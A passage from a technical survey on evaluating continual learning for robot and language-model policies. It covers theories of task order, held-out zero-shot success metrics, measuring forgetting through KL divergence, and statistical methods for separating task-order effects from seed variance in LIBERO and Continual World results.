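Preserving the skill from A with PackNet or EWC did not ensure that the agent could use it to learn C. Mean transfer after A and B was 0.19 with PackNet and 0.08 with EWC. In the last two sequences, where fine-tuning kept nearly all the benefit of A, agents using either method scored about as low as agents trained only on B.

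### Theories of task order

In the additive model, order has no effect on FWT if transfer is symmetric. Final error can depend on order even then, as Li and Hiratani (2025) prove in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*. They analyse a linear network, which multiplies its input by a single matrix of weights. In their model, a small number of hidden factors generate the inputs and correct outputs of every task, and the network trains on each task once, until its error stops falling. The matrices C^in and C^out describe how similar the tasks' inputs and outputs are, with tasks listed in training order. The average final error, summed over all tasks, is

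error = ‖(C^out)^{1/2} (I − (I + U)^{−1} C^in)‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, U is the part of C^in above the diagonal (its upper triangle), and ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. U appears because training on a task overwrites part of what the network learned before it, and can't overwrite what comes later. The inverse, (I + U)^{−1}, expands to I − U + U² − …, which tracks how the second task partly overwrites the first, the third partly overwrites that result, and so on. Rearranging the tasks changes these chains, even though each pair is exactly as similar as before.

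Suppose tasks A, B and C have the same correct outputs (all entries of C^out equal to 1). The input similarity is 0.5 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.25 for A and C. The formula gives an error of 0.20 for the orders ABC and BAC, and 0.07 for ACB. An untrained network would have an error of 3.

The best of these orders follows both rules that Li and Hiratani derive. One is to start with the least typical tasks and end with the most typical, which works best when tasks are fairly similar on average. The other is to make neighbouring tasks as dissimilar as possible. Both rules also beat random orders when Li and Hiratani trained small networks on image classification. They estimated the similarity of two tasks by training a network on each task, testing it on the other, and averaging the two results. Averaging would turn the invented effects of 12 and 2 into 7 in both directions, so it removes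 the asymmetry that drives FWT in the additive model.

An order that is good for final performance may be poor for forward transfer. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies linear tasks that a single set of weights could solve perfectly. Training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. In a greedy order, the next task is the unused one that requires the largest move, or the one with the largest current error. In experiments with 50 tasks, greedy orders reduced average loss faster than random ones.

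But Tsipory and colleagues also constructed sets of tasks on which a greedy order that uses each task only once leaves the final loss above a fixed level, however many tasks there are. For random orders, the expected loss after k tasks is at most a constant divided by √k. If the greedy order can repeat tasks, its loss is at most a constant divided by ∛k. The best next task generally depends on the current weights, so a table of pairwise similarities is not enough to find it.

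They also compare final loss with the loss on each task just before training on it, which is close to what before-training FWT measures. They argue geometrically that putting dissimilar tasks next to each other tends to reduce the final loss, while putting similar tasks next to each other often reduces the loss before training. They don't prove that this holds in general, but it suggests that an order chosen to raise AVG could lower FWT.

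The advice also depends on how the network trains. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) derive upper limits on forgetting for convex objectives, which have no poor local minima to get stuck in. The network sees each task's data once, without replay, and forgetting means that its weights have moved away from the best weights for earlier tasks. A larger gap between two tasks' best weights never lowers the limit, but how much it affects the limit depends on where the tasks fall in the order. For strongly convex objectives, where the error rises steeply enough away from the best weights, and with enough data per task, the limit is lower when similar tasks are far apart in the order. With less data, or for convex objectives in general, the part of the limit that depends on these gaps is lower when similar tasks are close together.

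Cao and colleagues also bound the order-dependent part of forward transfer, which they measure after training on each task. With strong convexity and enough data, this bound favours putting similar tasks next to each other, while their bound on forgetting favours the opposite under the same conditions. Both are worst-case bounds, so an order with a smaller bound won't necessarily do better in practice.

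In their experiments, small image classifiers forgot more when two similar tasks were further apart in the training order. On scrambled images of handwritten digits, average accuracy fell from 75.4% when the similar tasks were adjacent to 73.6% when they were five places apart. This conflicts with Li and Hiratani's advice to place dissimilar tasks next to each other. Training on each task only briefly, instead of until the error stops falling, may explain the difference, but neither study tests this.

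None of these theories covers reinforcement learning. They assume fixed data for each task, whereas an agent's success rate affects the data it collects. Under GRPO, for example, if earlier tasks raised success on a new task from 2% to 14%, the share of eight-attempt groups with no success to learn from would fall from about 85% to about 30%. A modest gain from earlier tasks could therefore determine whether the policy learns the new task at all within its training budget.

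## Testing held-out tasks to see whether general ability survives

Held-out success measures how a policy performs on tasks outside the training sequence. For a set H of held-out tasks,

ZS = (1/|H|) Σ S_{T,h}, summed over every task h in H,

where |H| is the number of tasks in the set. The abbreviation comes from "zero-shot", the usual term for attempting a task without having trained on it. In the worked matrix, ZS is 49%. The base policy scored 45% on the same tasks, so held-out success changed by +4 points over the sequence. As with AVG, evaluators should always report the change alongside the score.

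If the held-out column averages five tasks with 50 episodes each, the standard error of the change is about 4.5 points, so a gain of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Running 250 episodes per task would reduce the standard error to 2 points.

Hu and colleagues proposed the measure to test whether sequential training preserves or improves a VLA model's existing ability on untrained tasks, and to measure transfer in a way that depends less on task order than FWT does. In the additive model, the total change on a held-out task is the same for every task order.

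ZS also reflects more training than FWT. FWT measures success on each task after one to T − 1 earlier tasks, or T/2 on average, while ZS measures success on every held-out task after all T. If each training task raised success on every untrained task by the same amount, the change in ZS would be twice FWT. For sequential fine-tuning on LIBERO-Spatial, the change in ZS was 5.6 points and FWT was 3.9 points. The corresponding figures were 5.8 and 7.1 on LIBERO-Object, and 3.3 and 0.5 on LIBERO-Long. The ratio varies too much for either number to replace the other.

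### An earlier measure from image classification

Such a score was not useful in most continual-learning research, because a classifier with a separate output for each known class can't make sensible predictions about classes it wasn't trained on. This changed with models such as CLIP, which compares an image with written descriptions and can therefore attempt any set of named classes. In *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on 11 image collections in turn, from aircraft to pets, with 1,201 classes in total.

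Their "Transfer" score averages the entries above the diagonal, first within each task and then across tasks. In the worked matrix, task B has one such entry, 56. Task C has 30 and 42, which average 36, and task D has 58, 60 and 66, which average 61.3. Transfer is therefore (56 + 36 + 61.3)/3 = 51.1%, compared with 46.7% for the base policy on the same three tasks.

The Transfer average leaves out the first task, so it can change with task order even if the model doesn't change. Without any further training, CLIP scores 69.4% when the collections are in alphabetical order and 65.4% in another order. The alphabetical order begins with aircraft, on which CLIP is right only 24.3% of the time, so the average excludes its worst result. Subtracting the trained model's score from the original CLIP's score in the same order removes this effect. Zheng and colleagues' method, which keeps the model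 close to the original CLIP, scored 68.1% and 64.2% in the two orders, but its losses were almost equal, at 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

With the tasks in alphabetical order, plain sequential training lowered Transfer by 24.8 points. In the same run, average final accuracy on the 11 collections rose from 65.3% to 77.3%. Anyone looking only at the final average would have missed a severe loss of general ability during training.

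Transfer has the practical advantage of needing no extra tasks. But every task it uses eventually becomes a training task, so it can't measure how well the finished model handles tasks outside the sequence. ZS does measure this, but it requires keeping some tasks out of training.

### Retained ability in language models

Researchers who fine-tune language models often test retained ability on benchmarks largely unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

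A model may forget little only because it learned little, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, plotted new-task accuracy against scores on the old benchmarks, and compared each method's best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, the old scores barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp drops in the old scores. Selecting the best of many noisy results makes both methods look somewhat better than they are, but is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference.

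The researchers also looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting without any test of old abilities. The best predictor they found was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. KL divergence is zero when two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

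The image experiment also tested whether reinforcement learning itself protects against forgetting. A small network learned to respond to an odd digit with any odd digit and to an even digit with any even digit, so there were many ways to get a perfect score. The researchers calculated which perfect solution had the lowest KL divergence from the base network and used it to generate labels for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, and that reinforcement learning usually moves it less.

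Recording KL divergence during training takes little compute and can give an early warning, but an evaluator needs to check the order of the two policies. Shenfeld and colleagues use KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the base policy and π the fine-tuned one. It is large when the fine-tuned policy rarely takes actions that the base policy often took. Hu and colleagues cite their result but write KL(π‖π₀), which is large when the fine-tuned policy often takes actions that the base policy almost never took.

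Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning changes a model less. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, credits learning from failed attempts, according to Shenfeld and colleagues. They instead credit on-policy data, meaning attempts generated by the current model. They compared methods with and without each feature, and the on-policy methods retained more, including one that did not learn from failures.

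*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also supports the on-policy explanation. Models forgot severely when they trained only on answers generated by the initial model. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting, although full reinforcement learning remained the most effective. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, could resist forgetting just as well, so GRPO's way of scoring attempts doesn't seem essential.

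On-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. The simulated robot in Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues' 2024 study was also training by reinforcement learning when it got stuck at a drawer and forgot how to pick and place objects. KL divergence measured on those episodes would mostly reflect the robot's behavior at the drawer, so it might not reveal the forgetting. A direct test would start some episodes with the drawer already open. Hu and colleagues also conclude that on-policy learning isn't enough by itself for VLA models, since success on held-out tasks collapsed when they trained all the weights.

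High retention isn't always desirable either. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting* warns that methods that preserve a model's behaviour can also preserve its biases and unsafe capabilities. If training is meant to remove a behaviour, the evaluator should test for that behaviour separately and leave it out of ZS.

### Held-out results for robot policies

Hu and colleagues found that sequential fine-tuning improved held-out success on all five of their main benchmarks. The table gives percentages for the base policy and changes in percentage points.

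| Benchmark | Base policy, held-out tasks | Sequential fine-tuning, held-out tasks | Multi-task reference, held-out tasks | Sequential fine-tuning, training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 51.5 | +5.6 | −0.3 | +24.3 |
| LIBERO-Object | 19.6 | +5.8 | +8.0 | +37.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 83.4 | +3.3 | +1.8 | +6.8 |
| RoboCasa | 18.8 | +2.7 | +2.0 | +10.6 |
| ManiSkill | 40.0 | +11.0 | +10.7 | +19.4 |

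Held-out tasks always gained less than training tasks. On LIBERO-Object, the final policy succeeded in 93.2% of episodes with the groceries it had trained on. With the held-out groceries, it succeeded in only 25.4%, a gain of 5.8 percentage points.

The base policy's starting score on the held-out tasks limits what each result can show. On LIBERO-Object, losing all ability on these tasks would lower the score by only 19.6 points, so the benchmark is a weak test of retention. LIBERO-Long is a much better test of retention because the base policy started at 83.4 points, but that high score leaves little room for improvement.

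Hu and colleagues also ran LIBERO experiments in which the camera position, the lighting or the robot's position differed between tasks. With these included, sequential fine-tuning finished with higher held-out success than the multi-task reference in seven of eight settings, but in four of those seven the gap was between 0.3 and 0.8 points, less than one standard error. The clearest advantages were 5.9 points on LIBERO-Spatial and 2.9 points with different camera positions. In the camera experiment, held-out success fell for both policies, by 0.6 points with sequential fine-tuning and 3.6 with multi-task training.

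They hypothesize that changing the objective from task to task may keep the policy from fitting the training tasks too closely. The evidence for an advantage over multi-task training is modest. The evidence is stronger that sequential fine-tuning did little or no harm to nearby skills in any of the eight settings, which is the more useful finding.

Adding protection against forgetting didn't improve held-out success overall. Averaged over the three LIBERO suites, sequential fine-tuning gained 4.9 points, EWC 3.3 and replay of expert demonstrations 1.6. Expert replay was the only sequential method that lowered held-out success on any suite, by 2.3 points on LIBERO-Spatial and 0.1 on LIBERO-Long. It was also the only one that trained on demonstrations during the sequence, but that may not explain the losses, because it had the largest gain of any sequential method on LIBERO-Object, at 7.1 points.

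### Choosing the held-out tasks

All these held-out tasks come from the same benchmark as the training tasks, and many are close variants of them:

| Benchmark | Examples of training tasks | Examples of held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Move the bowl from next to the ramekin, or from on top of the cookie box, to the plate | Move the bowl from on top of the ramekin, or from next to the cookie box, to the plate |
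| LIBERO-Object | Put the tomato sauce or the butter in the basket | Put the ketchup or the cream cheese in the basket |
| LIBERO-Long | Put the alphabet soup and the cream cheese box in the basket | Put the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket; turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it |
| RoboCasa | Turn on the sink faucet; close the drawer | Turn off the sink faucet; turn on the microwave |
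| ManiSkill | Put the carrot or the bread on the plate | Put the hamburger or the toy bear on the plate |

A high score on these tasks is evidence of nearby generalisation, such as handling a new object with a familiar movement, but little evidence that the robot can still do something quite different. The stove task in LIBERO-Long is further from the training tasks than the soup task, so even the average for one suite combines nearer and further tasks.

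Some held-out tasks also conflict with a trained task. For example, a policy that has just learned to turn on a faucet might turn it the wrong way when asked to turn it off. Such tasks are worth including because they can reveal that a policy has stopped following the instruction, but the evaluator should report each task's results separately.

Shenfeld and colleagues' robot experiment is a good model for testing tasks that are less similar to the training task. They trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, to pick up a can, then tested it on opening and closing drawers. The drawer tasks use the same robot but require a different movement, and practice with the can is unlikely to teach them.

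The base policy must have some success on any task meant to test retention. This could be a problem in Hu and colleagues' setting, because they prepared their base policies with data from the benchmark in question, and a policy prepared for moving bowls may never open a microwave. The evaluator should test a range of candidate tasks before the sequence begins. If the base policy fails all the distant ones, the evaluator needs a more broadly prepared base policy or has to accept that the experiment can't measure retention of distant skills.

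Where possible, the evaluator should list all tasks with a suitable base success rate and then divide them at random into training and held-out tasks. This avoids an imbalance like the one on LIBERO-Object, where the held-out tasks were much harder from the start.

Choosing the training settings with the highest ZS on the held-out tasks also inflates ZS, just as choosing the best checkpoint does. Using a separate set of validation tasks to choose settings avoids this. Hu and colleagues don't state which score they used.

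### Whether the policy has already seen the tasks

A task held out of the sequence may still have been part of the model's earlier training. Hu and colleagues don't state which tasks appeared in the demonstrations used to prepare their base policies. If the demonstrations included the held-out tasks, ZS measures how well the policy keeps and improves skills it has already been shown, which is useful to know but isn't zero-shot success in the ordinary sense.

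There are reasons to suspect that they did. LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object each have ten tasks and ten demonstrations, which could mean one demonstration per task, although it could also mean two for each of the five training tasks. RLinf, the framework used in the study, starts its own models for these suites from checkpoints labelled "traj1", which probably means one demonstrated trajectory per task. Hu and colleagues don't name their checkpoints, so this is only a hint.

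LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task, so the five LIBERO-Long training tasks account for at most 250. If all 432 demonstrations used in the preparation came from LIBERO-Long, at least 182 showed held-out tasks.

The tasks may also have been in the pretraining data, as Zhu and colleagues suspect. They point out that rescaling a robot policy's outputs can leak some information about future tasks, too, though less obviously. The outputs are usually rescaled to match the range of movements in the policy's training data, and studies often calculate that range from all the tasks before the sequence begins. If the calculation includes the held-out tasks, information about those leaks as well.

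The evaluator should record whether each held-out task appeared in pretraining or was used to prepare the base policy or calculate movement ranges. The simplest way to support a claim of zero-shot success is to prepare the base policy with demonstrations of the training tasks only. If that policy fails on every held-out task, the evaluator can add demonstrations for half of them and report results for each half separately.

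### What the average can hide

As with NBT, an average over held-out tasks can hide losses on some of them behind gains on others. Suppose the worked matrix has five held-out tasks, each at 45% for the base policy. If four rise to 55% and one falls to 25%, the average is 49%, the same as if all five had risen by 4 points, but the drop is unacceptable for a robot that needs the fifth skill.

Real results can be almost as uneven. When Zheng and colleagues trained CLIP sequentially, it lost an average of 24.8 points, with a loss of 12.5 on textures and 44.2 on car models. Held-out sets are usually small enough that evaluators can report the result for every task.

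We also cannot tell from the change in ZS how much the policy forgot and how much it learned. A gain of 4 points could mean that the policy lost nothing and learned a little, or lost a good deal and learned slightly more. Comparing results position by position gives some indication. Suppose the base policy succeeds from 45 of 100 fixed starting positions and the final policy from 49. The final policy may have kept 43 of the 45 and added 6, or kept 30 and added 19. The policy has changed far more in the second case, although ZS is the same in both.

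Even this comparison doesn't fully separate retention from transfer, because the policy may have lost a skill during one task and regained it during another. Some of the changes may also be due to chance.

### A near set, a far set and a test after every task

The best solution is to use two held-out sets and report their results separately. The near set contains variants of the training tasks, such as new objects or positions, and shows whether the policy generalizes beyond those it was trained on. The far set contains tasks that require skills the sequence is unlikely to teach, such as opening a drawer when all the training tasks involve putting groceries in a basket. Little transfer to these tasks is likely, so a drop in performance on them is good evidence that the policy has lost earlier abilities. Averaging the two sets could hide that loss behind gains on the near set.

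Base success rates around 50% suit the near set because they leave room for both gains and losses. Higher rates, perhaps 60 to 90%, are better for the far set because its purpose is to detect losses. Each set should have at least four or five tasks, since one unusual task can dominate the average of a smaller set.

Testing both sets after every training task helps find the cause of a change. In the worked matrix, held-out success starts at 45%, then goes to 48%, 50%, 47% and 49%. Testing only at the start and end would show the 4-point gain but miss the 3-point fall while the policy trained on task C. With enough episodes to rule out chance, such a fall would identify C as the task to investigate.

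A sequence of five tasks has six rows. Testing two sets of five held-out tasks in every row, at 200 episodes per test, takes 12,000 episodes, or 23% of the number used for training on LIBERO-Spatial. If that is too many, the evaluator can test the first and last rows thoroughly, use 50 episodes per test for the rows in between, and retest the saved policy wherever there is a suspicious drop.

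## Repeating the evaluation over several task orders

To find out how much a result depends on task order, the evaluator has to train on the same tasks in other orders, because the effects of training often aren't additive. If they were, held-out success would be the same for every order, and averaging FWT over an order and its reverse would give the mean over all orders. Repeating the evaluation requires many more training episodes. One LIBERO-Spatial sequence takes 51,200, so four orders with three seeds each take 614,400.

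### Choosing the orders

Three tasks have six possible orders, four have 24 and five have 120. With up to four tasks, it may be practical to run every order, so that the choice of orders adds no error. Orders that begin with the same sequence of tasks can share that part of the training, which reduces the total for four tasks from 96 rounds of training to 64. Runs that share saved weights also share the random variation from that early training, so the evaluator still has to repeat the whole set with other seeds.

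With five or more tasks, the evaluator has to choose a sample of task orders, preferably with a random number generator before training starts. In a small random sample, several orders may start with the same task. Li and colleagues recommend balancing the starting tasks, because the starting task mattered most in their experiment. One way to do this is to shuffle five tasks, label them A to E, and run the five rotations (ABCDE, BCDEA and so on) and their reverses. Each task then starts two of the ten orders and comes before every other task in half of them. However, each task is only ever next to the same two tasks, so the evaluator learns little about the effect of other pairings.

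Repeating the evaluation with just one task order and its reverse requires the least computation. Two orders can give a reasonable estimate of the mean, but they are almost useless for estimating how widely results vary.

Some task orders are more relevant than others. If a robot will always learn to grasp before it learns to stack, the orders that start with stacking don't matter. Li and colleagues propose weighting each order and reporting both the weights and the weighted average. A method that beats another in every order wins whatever the weights are. If each method wins in some orders, which one wins overall can depend on the weights, so the evaluator should fix them before seeing the results.

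### Separating order from chance

Two runs with different task orders usually also have different seeds, so a difference in their results could come from the order or the seed. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, controlled for the seed. They generated 14 sets of six image-classification tasks, and on each set they trained a baseline network, a control network with the same task order but a new seed, and a third network with a new order and a new seed. Average accuracy and average forgetting differed more from the baseline when both the order and the seed changed than when only the seed changed (p = 0.012 for each).

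This design shows that order matters on average across many sets of tasks. An evaluator with only one set needs several seeds in each of several orders. The law of total variance then separates the two sources of variation. If Z is the value of a metric in one complete run and o is the task order,

Var(Z) = E_o[Var(Z | o)] + Var_o(E[Z | o]).

The total variance is the average variance between seeds within an order plus the variance between the orders' true means. Running one order with many seeds estimates only the seed variance.

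The measured means of several orders will differ even if order has no effect, because each is an average over a few seeds. Their variance therefore has to be corrected:

order variance ≈ variance of the order means − average of their squared standard errors.

If the result is negative, the estimate is zero.

For a fixed number of runs, using more task orders gives a better estimate of the overall mean than using more seeds per order. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across orders and 2 points across seeds within an order, and the evaluator can do 12 runs.

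| Orders | Seeds per order | Standard error of the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.8 |

Running a single order 12 times would give a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is correct for that order but much too small for the mean over all orders. Twelve orders with one seed each give the best estimate of that mean but can't separate the effect of task order from variation between seeds. Six orders with two seeds each are a good compromise.

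A few task orders give only a rough estimate of the spread between orders. With four orders, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of the order means runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, compared with about 0.8 to 1.5 times with 20 orders. When comparing methods, the evaluator should run them all in the same orders, so that an unusually favourable order doesn't help just one of them.

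### Four orders of LIBERO-Spatial

Hu and colleagues repeated sequential fine-tuning on the five LIBERO-Spatial tasks in three additional orders. The table gives the mean and standard error over three seeds, in percentages or percentage points.

| Order | AVG | NBT | FWT | ZS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 3.9 ± 1.5 | 57.1 ± 1.1 |
| Re-order 1 | 79.8 ± 0.5 | 1.4 ± 1.4 | 3.5 ± 0.3 | 54.4 ± 0.8 |
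| Re-order 2 | 81.2 ± 1.0 | 1.6 ± 1.7 | 0.8 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 0.5 |
| Re-order 3 | 80.2 ± 1.0 | −0.3 ± 0.5 | 2.4 ± 1.3 | 57.6 ± 1.0 |

The base policy's held-out success was 51.5%, so ZS rose by 5.6, 2.9, 4.2 and 6.1 points. (Hu and colleagues print the second of these gains as 3.9, which doesn't match their own success rates.)

FWT varied by 3.1 points across the four task orders, and ZS by 3.2. The variance correction shows how much of this variation could come from seeds alone.

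| Metric | Variance of the four means | Expected from seeds alone | Estimated standard deviation between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0 |
| NBT | 0.82 | 1.34 | 0 |
| FWT | 1.92 | 1.43 | 0.7 |
| ZS | 2.09 | 0.78 | 1.1 |

None of these is good evidence of an order effect. An analysis of variance, which tests whether the order means differ by more than chance would explain, gives p of about 0.33 for FWT and 0.12 for ZS. Order may still matter, because three seeds are too few to detect a moderate effect. Within an order, FWT has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points across seeds, so reliably detecting a true difference of 3 points between two orders would take about nine seeds in each.

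Hu and colleagues introduced ZS partly to avoid FWT's dependence on task order, but their experiment does not show that ZS depends on it less. The evidence of an order effect is weak for both and, if anything, slightly stronger for ZS. These results therefore don't establish that using held-out tasks solves the problem for a real policy.

The first of ZS's two advantages is that it varies less across task orders, relative to the gain it measures. Someone who ran only one of these orders could have reported an FWT between 0.8 and 3.9 points, an almost fivefold difference, while the gain in ZS would have been between 2.9 and 6.1 points, a twofold difference.

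Errors in row 0 also don't affect comparisons of ZS between orders. ZS always subtracts the same held-out rates, so an error in them shifts every order equally. FWT leaves out the first task, so two orders that start with different tasks subtract different sets of base success rates. If the evaluator measures each rate once, with 50 episodes, sampling error alone typically makes FWT differ by about 2.5 points between two such orders. With 250 episodes, the difference is still about 1.1 points. Extra seeds don't reduce this error, and the difference looks exactly like an effect of order.

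Hu and colleagues' main conclusions hold in all four task orders. Average forgetting was never above 1.6 points, and held-out success was always higher than the multi-task reference's 51.2%.

### Agents that learn from scratch

Order effects are much clearer in *Continual World*, where the agent starts from random weights. Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on the benchmark's ten tasks in the standard order and in two random orders. They measured forward transfer by learning speed.

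| Method | Measure | Standard order | Random order 1 | Random order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | Final success | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Forgetting | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| | Forward transfer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| EWC | Final success | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| | Forgetting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| | Forward transfer | 0.02 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| PackNet | Final success | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
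| | Forgetting | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| | Forward transfer | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

EWC forgot little in any of the three task orders, but its final success was about 0.2 lower in the two random orders than in the original one. Adding forgetting to final success gives the success rate just after training on each task, which was 0.69 in the original order and 0.48 and 0.53 in the random orders. The lower final success was therefore mostly due to the agent learning the tasks less well, rather than forgetting them.

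*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (Wang, Gupta and MacLellan, 2026) describes a weakness of EWC that could explain this. EWC keeps the network's weights close to those that solved earlier tasks, so it learns poorly when the next task has no good solution nearby. Whether it has one may depend on which tasks came before.

Tuning may also have contributed. Wołczyk and colleagues chose the shared training settings on the standard sequence and kept all settings the same for the other orders. EWC's penalty, for example, could be well suited to the standard order and too strong for others. To measure sensitivity to order, an evaluator should tune on one set of orders and test on another.

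#### Conflicting figures for PackNet

PackNet has the highest final success in all three orders, followed by EWC and then sequential fine-tuning. The ranking by forward transfer is less certain because *Continual World* contains two sets of results for PackNet on the standard ten-task sequence. The main results give a final success of 0.83 and forward transfer of 0.21 (90% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.25). The experiments on task order and network design give a final success of 0.87 and forward transfer of 0.38 (0.36 to 0.41). The intervals for forward transfer don't overlap, so different seeds are an unlikely explanation. Wołczyk and colleagues don't explain the difference.

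PackNet transfers better than sequential fine-tuning in the standard order if its figure is 0.38, but worse if it is 0.21. The gap between these two figures is also larger than the gap between PackNet's best and worst results in the table above, so an undocumented change in the set-up can matter as much as task order.

#### Twenty random orders

Wołczyk and colleagues also averaged results over 20 random task orders. The table compares these averages with the main ten-task results and gives 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

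| Method | Final success, standard order | Final success, random orders | Forward transfer, standard order | Forward transfer, random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.10 (0.10 to 0.11) | 0.08 (0.07 to 0.09) | 0.32 (0.28 to 0.35) | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.24) |
| EWC | 0.66 (0.62 to 0.69) | 0.53 (0.48 to 0.58) | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) | −0.31 (−0.43 to −0.18) |
| PackNet | 0.83 (0.81 to 0.85) | 0.72 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.21 (0.16 to 0.25) | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.05) |

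PackNet and EWC still had the highest final success, as they did in a separate test on random orders of 30 tasks. Sequential fine-tuning had clearly higher forward transfer than PackNet.

All eight methods in the experiment had lower final success and lower forward transfer in random orders than in the standard one. The standard order therefore seems easy, at least with these settings. Results from the standard order alone will probably overstate how well a method would do on the same tasks in other orders.

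The widths of the intervals give a rough idea of how much order matters. If the researchers ran each random order once, both sets of intervals come from about 20 runs, but only the random-order runs include variation between orders. EWC's interval for forward transfer is 0.14 wide in the standard order and 0.25 wide across random orders. Variance is proportional to the square of the width, so order would account for about 1 − (0.14/0.25)² = 69% of the variance in forward transfer. By the same calculation, order would account for about half the variance in EWC's final success and none of the variance in its forgetting. These figures are approximate because the published intervals are rounded and seeds may matter more in some orders than in others.

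#### Other control tasks

In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on all six orders of three simulated movement tasks: Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and Swimmer (no legs). They used evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of the policy's weights and move the weights towards the alterations that earn the most reward. With replay, training on either legged body first helped with Swimmer, but training on Swimmer first gave weak or negative transfer to the legged bodies. Starting with Swimmer would therefore make average forward transfer look poor.

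Pitzalis and colleagues reported transfer for each pair of tasks, averaged over the orders, which makes this asymmetry visible. But each average covers only three of the six orders, because a given task comes before another in only half of them. They also chose their training settings using a single order.

LIBERO found that the performance of both replay and PackNet varied with task order when a robot learned from demonstrations.

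### Order effects on individual tasks

A policy can have the same AVG in every task order even if the order greatly affects individual tasks. In the worked matrix, the order was A, B, C, D, and final success was 70%, 84%, 64% and 92%. Suppose the reverse order gives 90%, 78%, 70% and 72% for A through D. AVG is 77.5% for both orders, but success on A and on D differs by 20 points.

*Scalable and Order-robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition* (2019), a study of image classification, proposes scores for this. A task's order-normalized performance disparity (OPD) is the gap between its best and worst performance across R random orders:

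OPD_t = max(P_t^1, …, P_t^R) − min(P_t^1, …, P_t^R),

where P_t^r is performance on task t in order r. The maximum OPD (MOPD) is the largest of these gaps, and the average OPD (AOPD) is their mean over all tasks. In the example, the gaps are 20, 6, 6 and 20 points, so MOPD is 20 and AOPD is 13.

MOPD is useful when a robot must not do badly on any task because of an unlucky order. However, both MOPD and AOPD rise with noise and with the number of orders. Suppose order has no effect and true success is always 80%. With 50 episodes per test and each order averaged over three seeds, AOPD would still be about 7.6 points with five orders and about 10 with ten. Two papers' scores are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same number of orders, seeds and test episodes. The standard deviation between orders, corrected for seeds, doesn't have this problem.

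### The importance of the starting task

Li and colleagues trained four methods to forecast road users' movements. They trained each method on four tasks in all 24 possible orders, with three seeds per order, for a total of 288 runs. They measured current-task error (the error on each task just after training on it) and backward transfer, each with two metrics: the distance between the predicted and true endpoints, and the miss rate, which is the percentage of predictions that were too far off. The table shows what share of the variation each factor explained.

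| Measure | Order | Method | Order and method combined | Seeds | Order, without the hardest starting task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-task error, distance | 71.3% | 1.3% | 11.3% | 16.0% | 30.6% |
| Current-task error, miss rate | 64.6% | 1.7% | 10.3% | 23.4% | 24.5% |
| Backward transfer, distance | 76.3% | 0.9% | 9.7% | 13.1% | 19.3% |
| Backward transfer, miss rate | 91.3% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 39.5% |

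"Order and method combined" means that some methods responded differently to the same order. The choice of method explained very little, although people usually run such an evaluation to choose a method.

Which task came first accounted for 90% to 99% of the order effect. One task, urban merging, had 5,378 examples, 10 to 25 times fewer than the others. The average error just after training on it was 21.5 metres when it came first and 1.2 metres when it came last. In the table's final column, which leaves out the six orders that began with urban merging, order explained much less. Some of that remaining effect is chance, since seeds alone would be expected to produce about 6 of the 30.6 percentage points in the column's top row.

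Results from single orders were misleading. The four methods' ranking by current-task error, measured as distance, was exactly reversed between the orders A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C. The two orders are identical for the first two tasks, and Li and colleagues traced both rankings mainly to chance variation while the network learned the first task. Without repeated seeds, the reversal could easily be mistaken for an effect of swapping the last two tasks.

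A pretrained policy that already succeeds half the time may be less sensitive to which task comes first. But the first task could still matter in reinforcement learning if the policy almost never succeeds on it, because the policy then has few successes to learn from.

#### The weight of the first task

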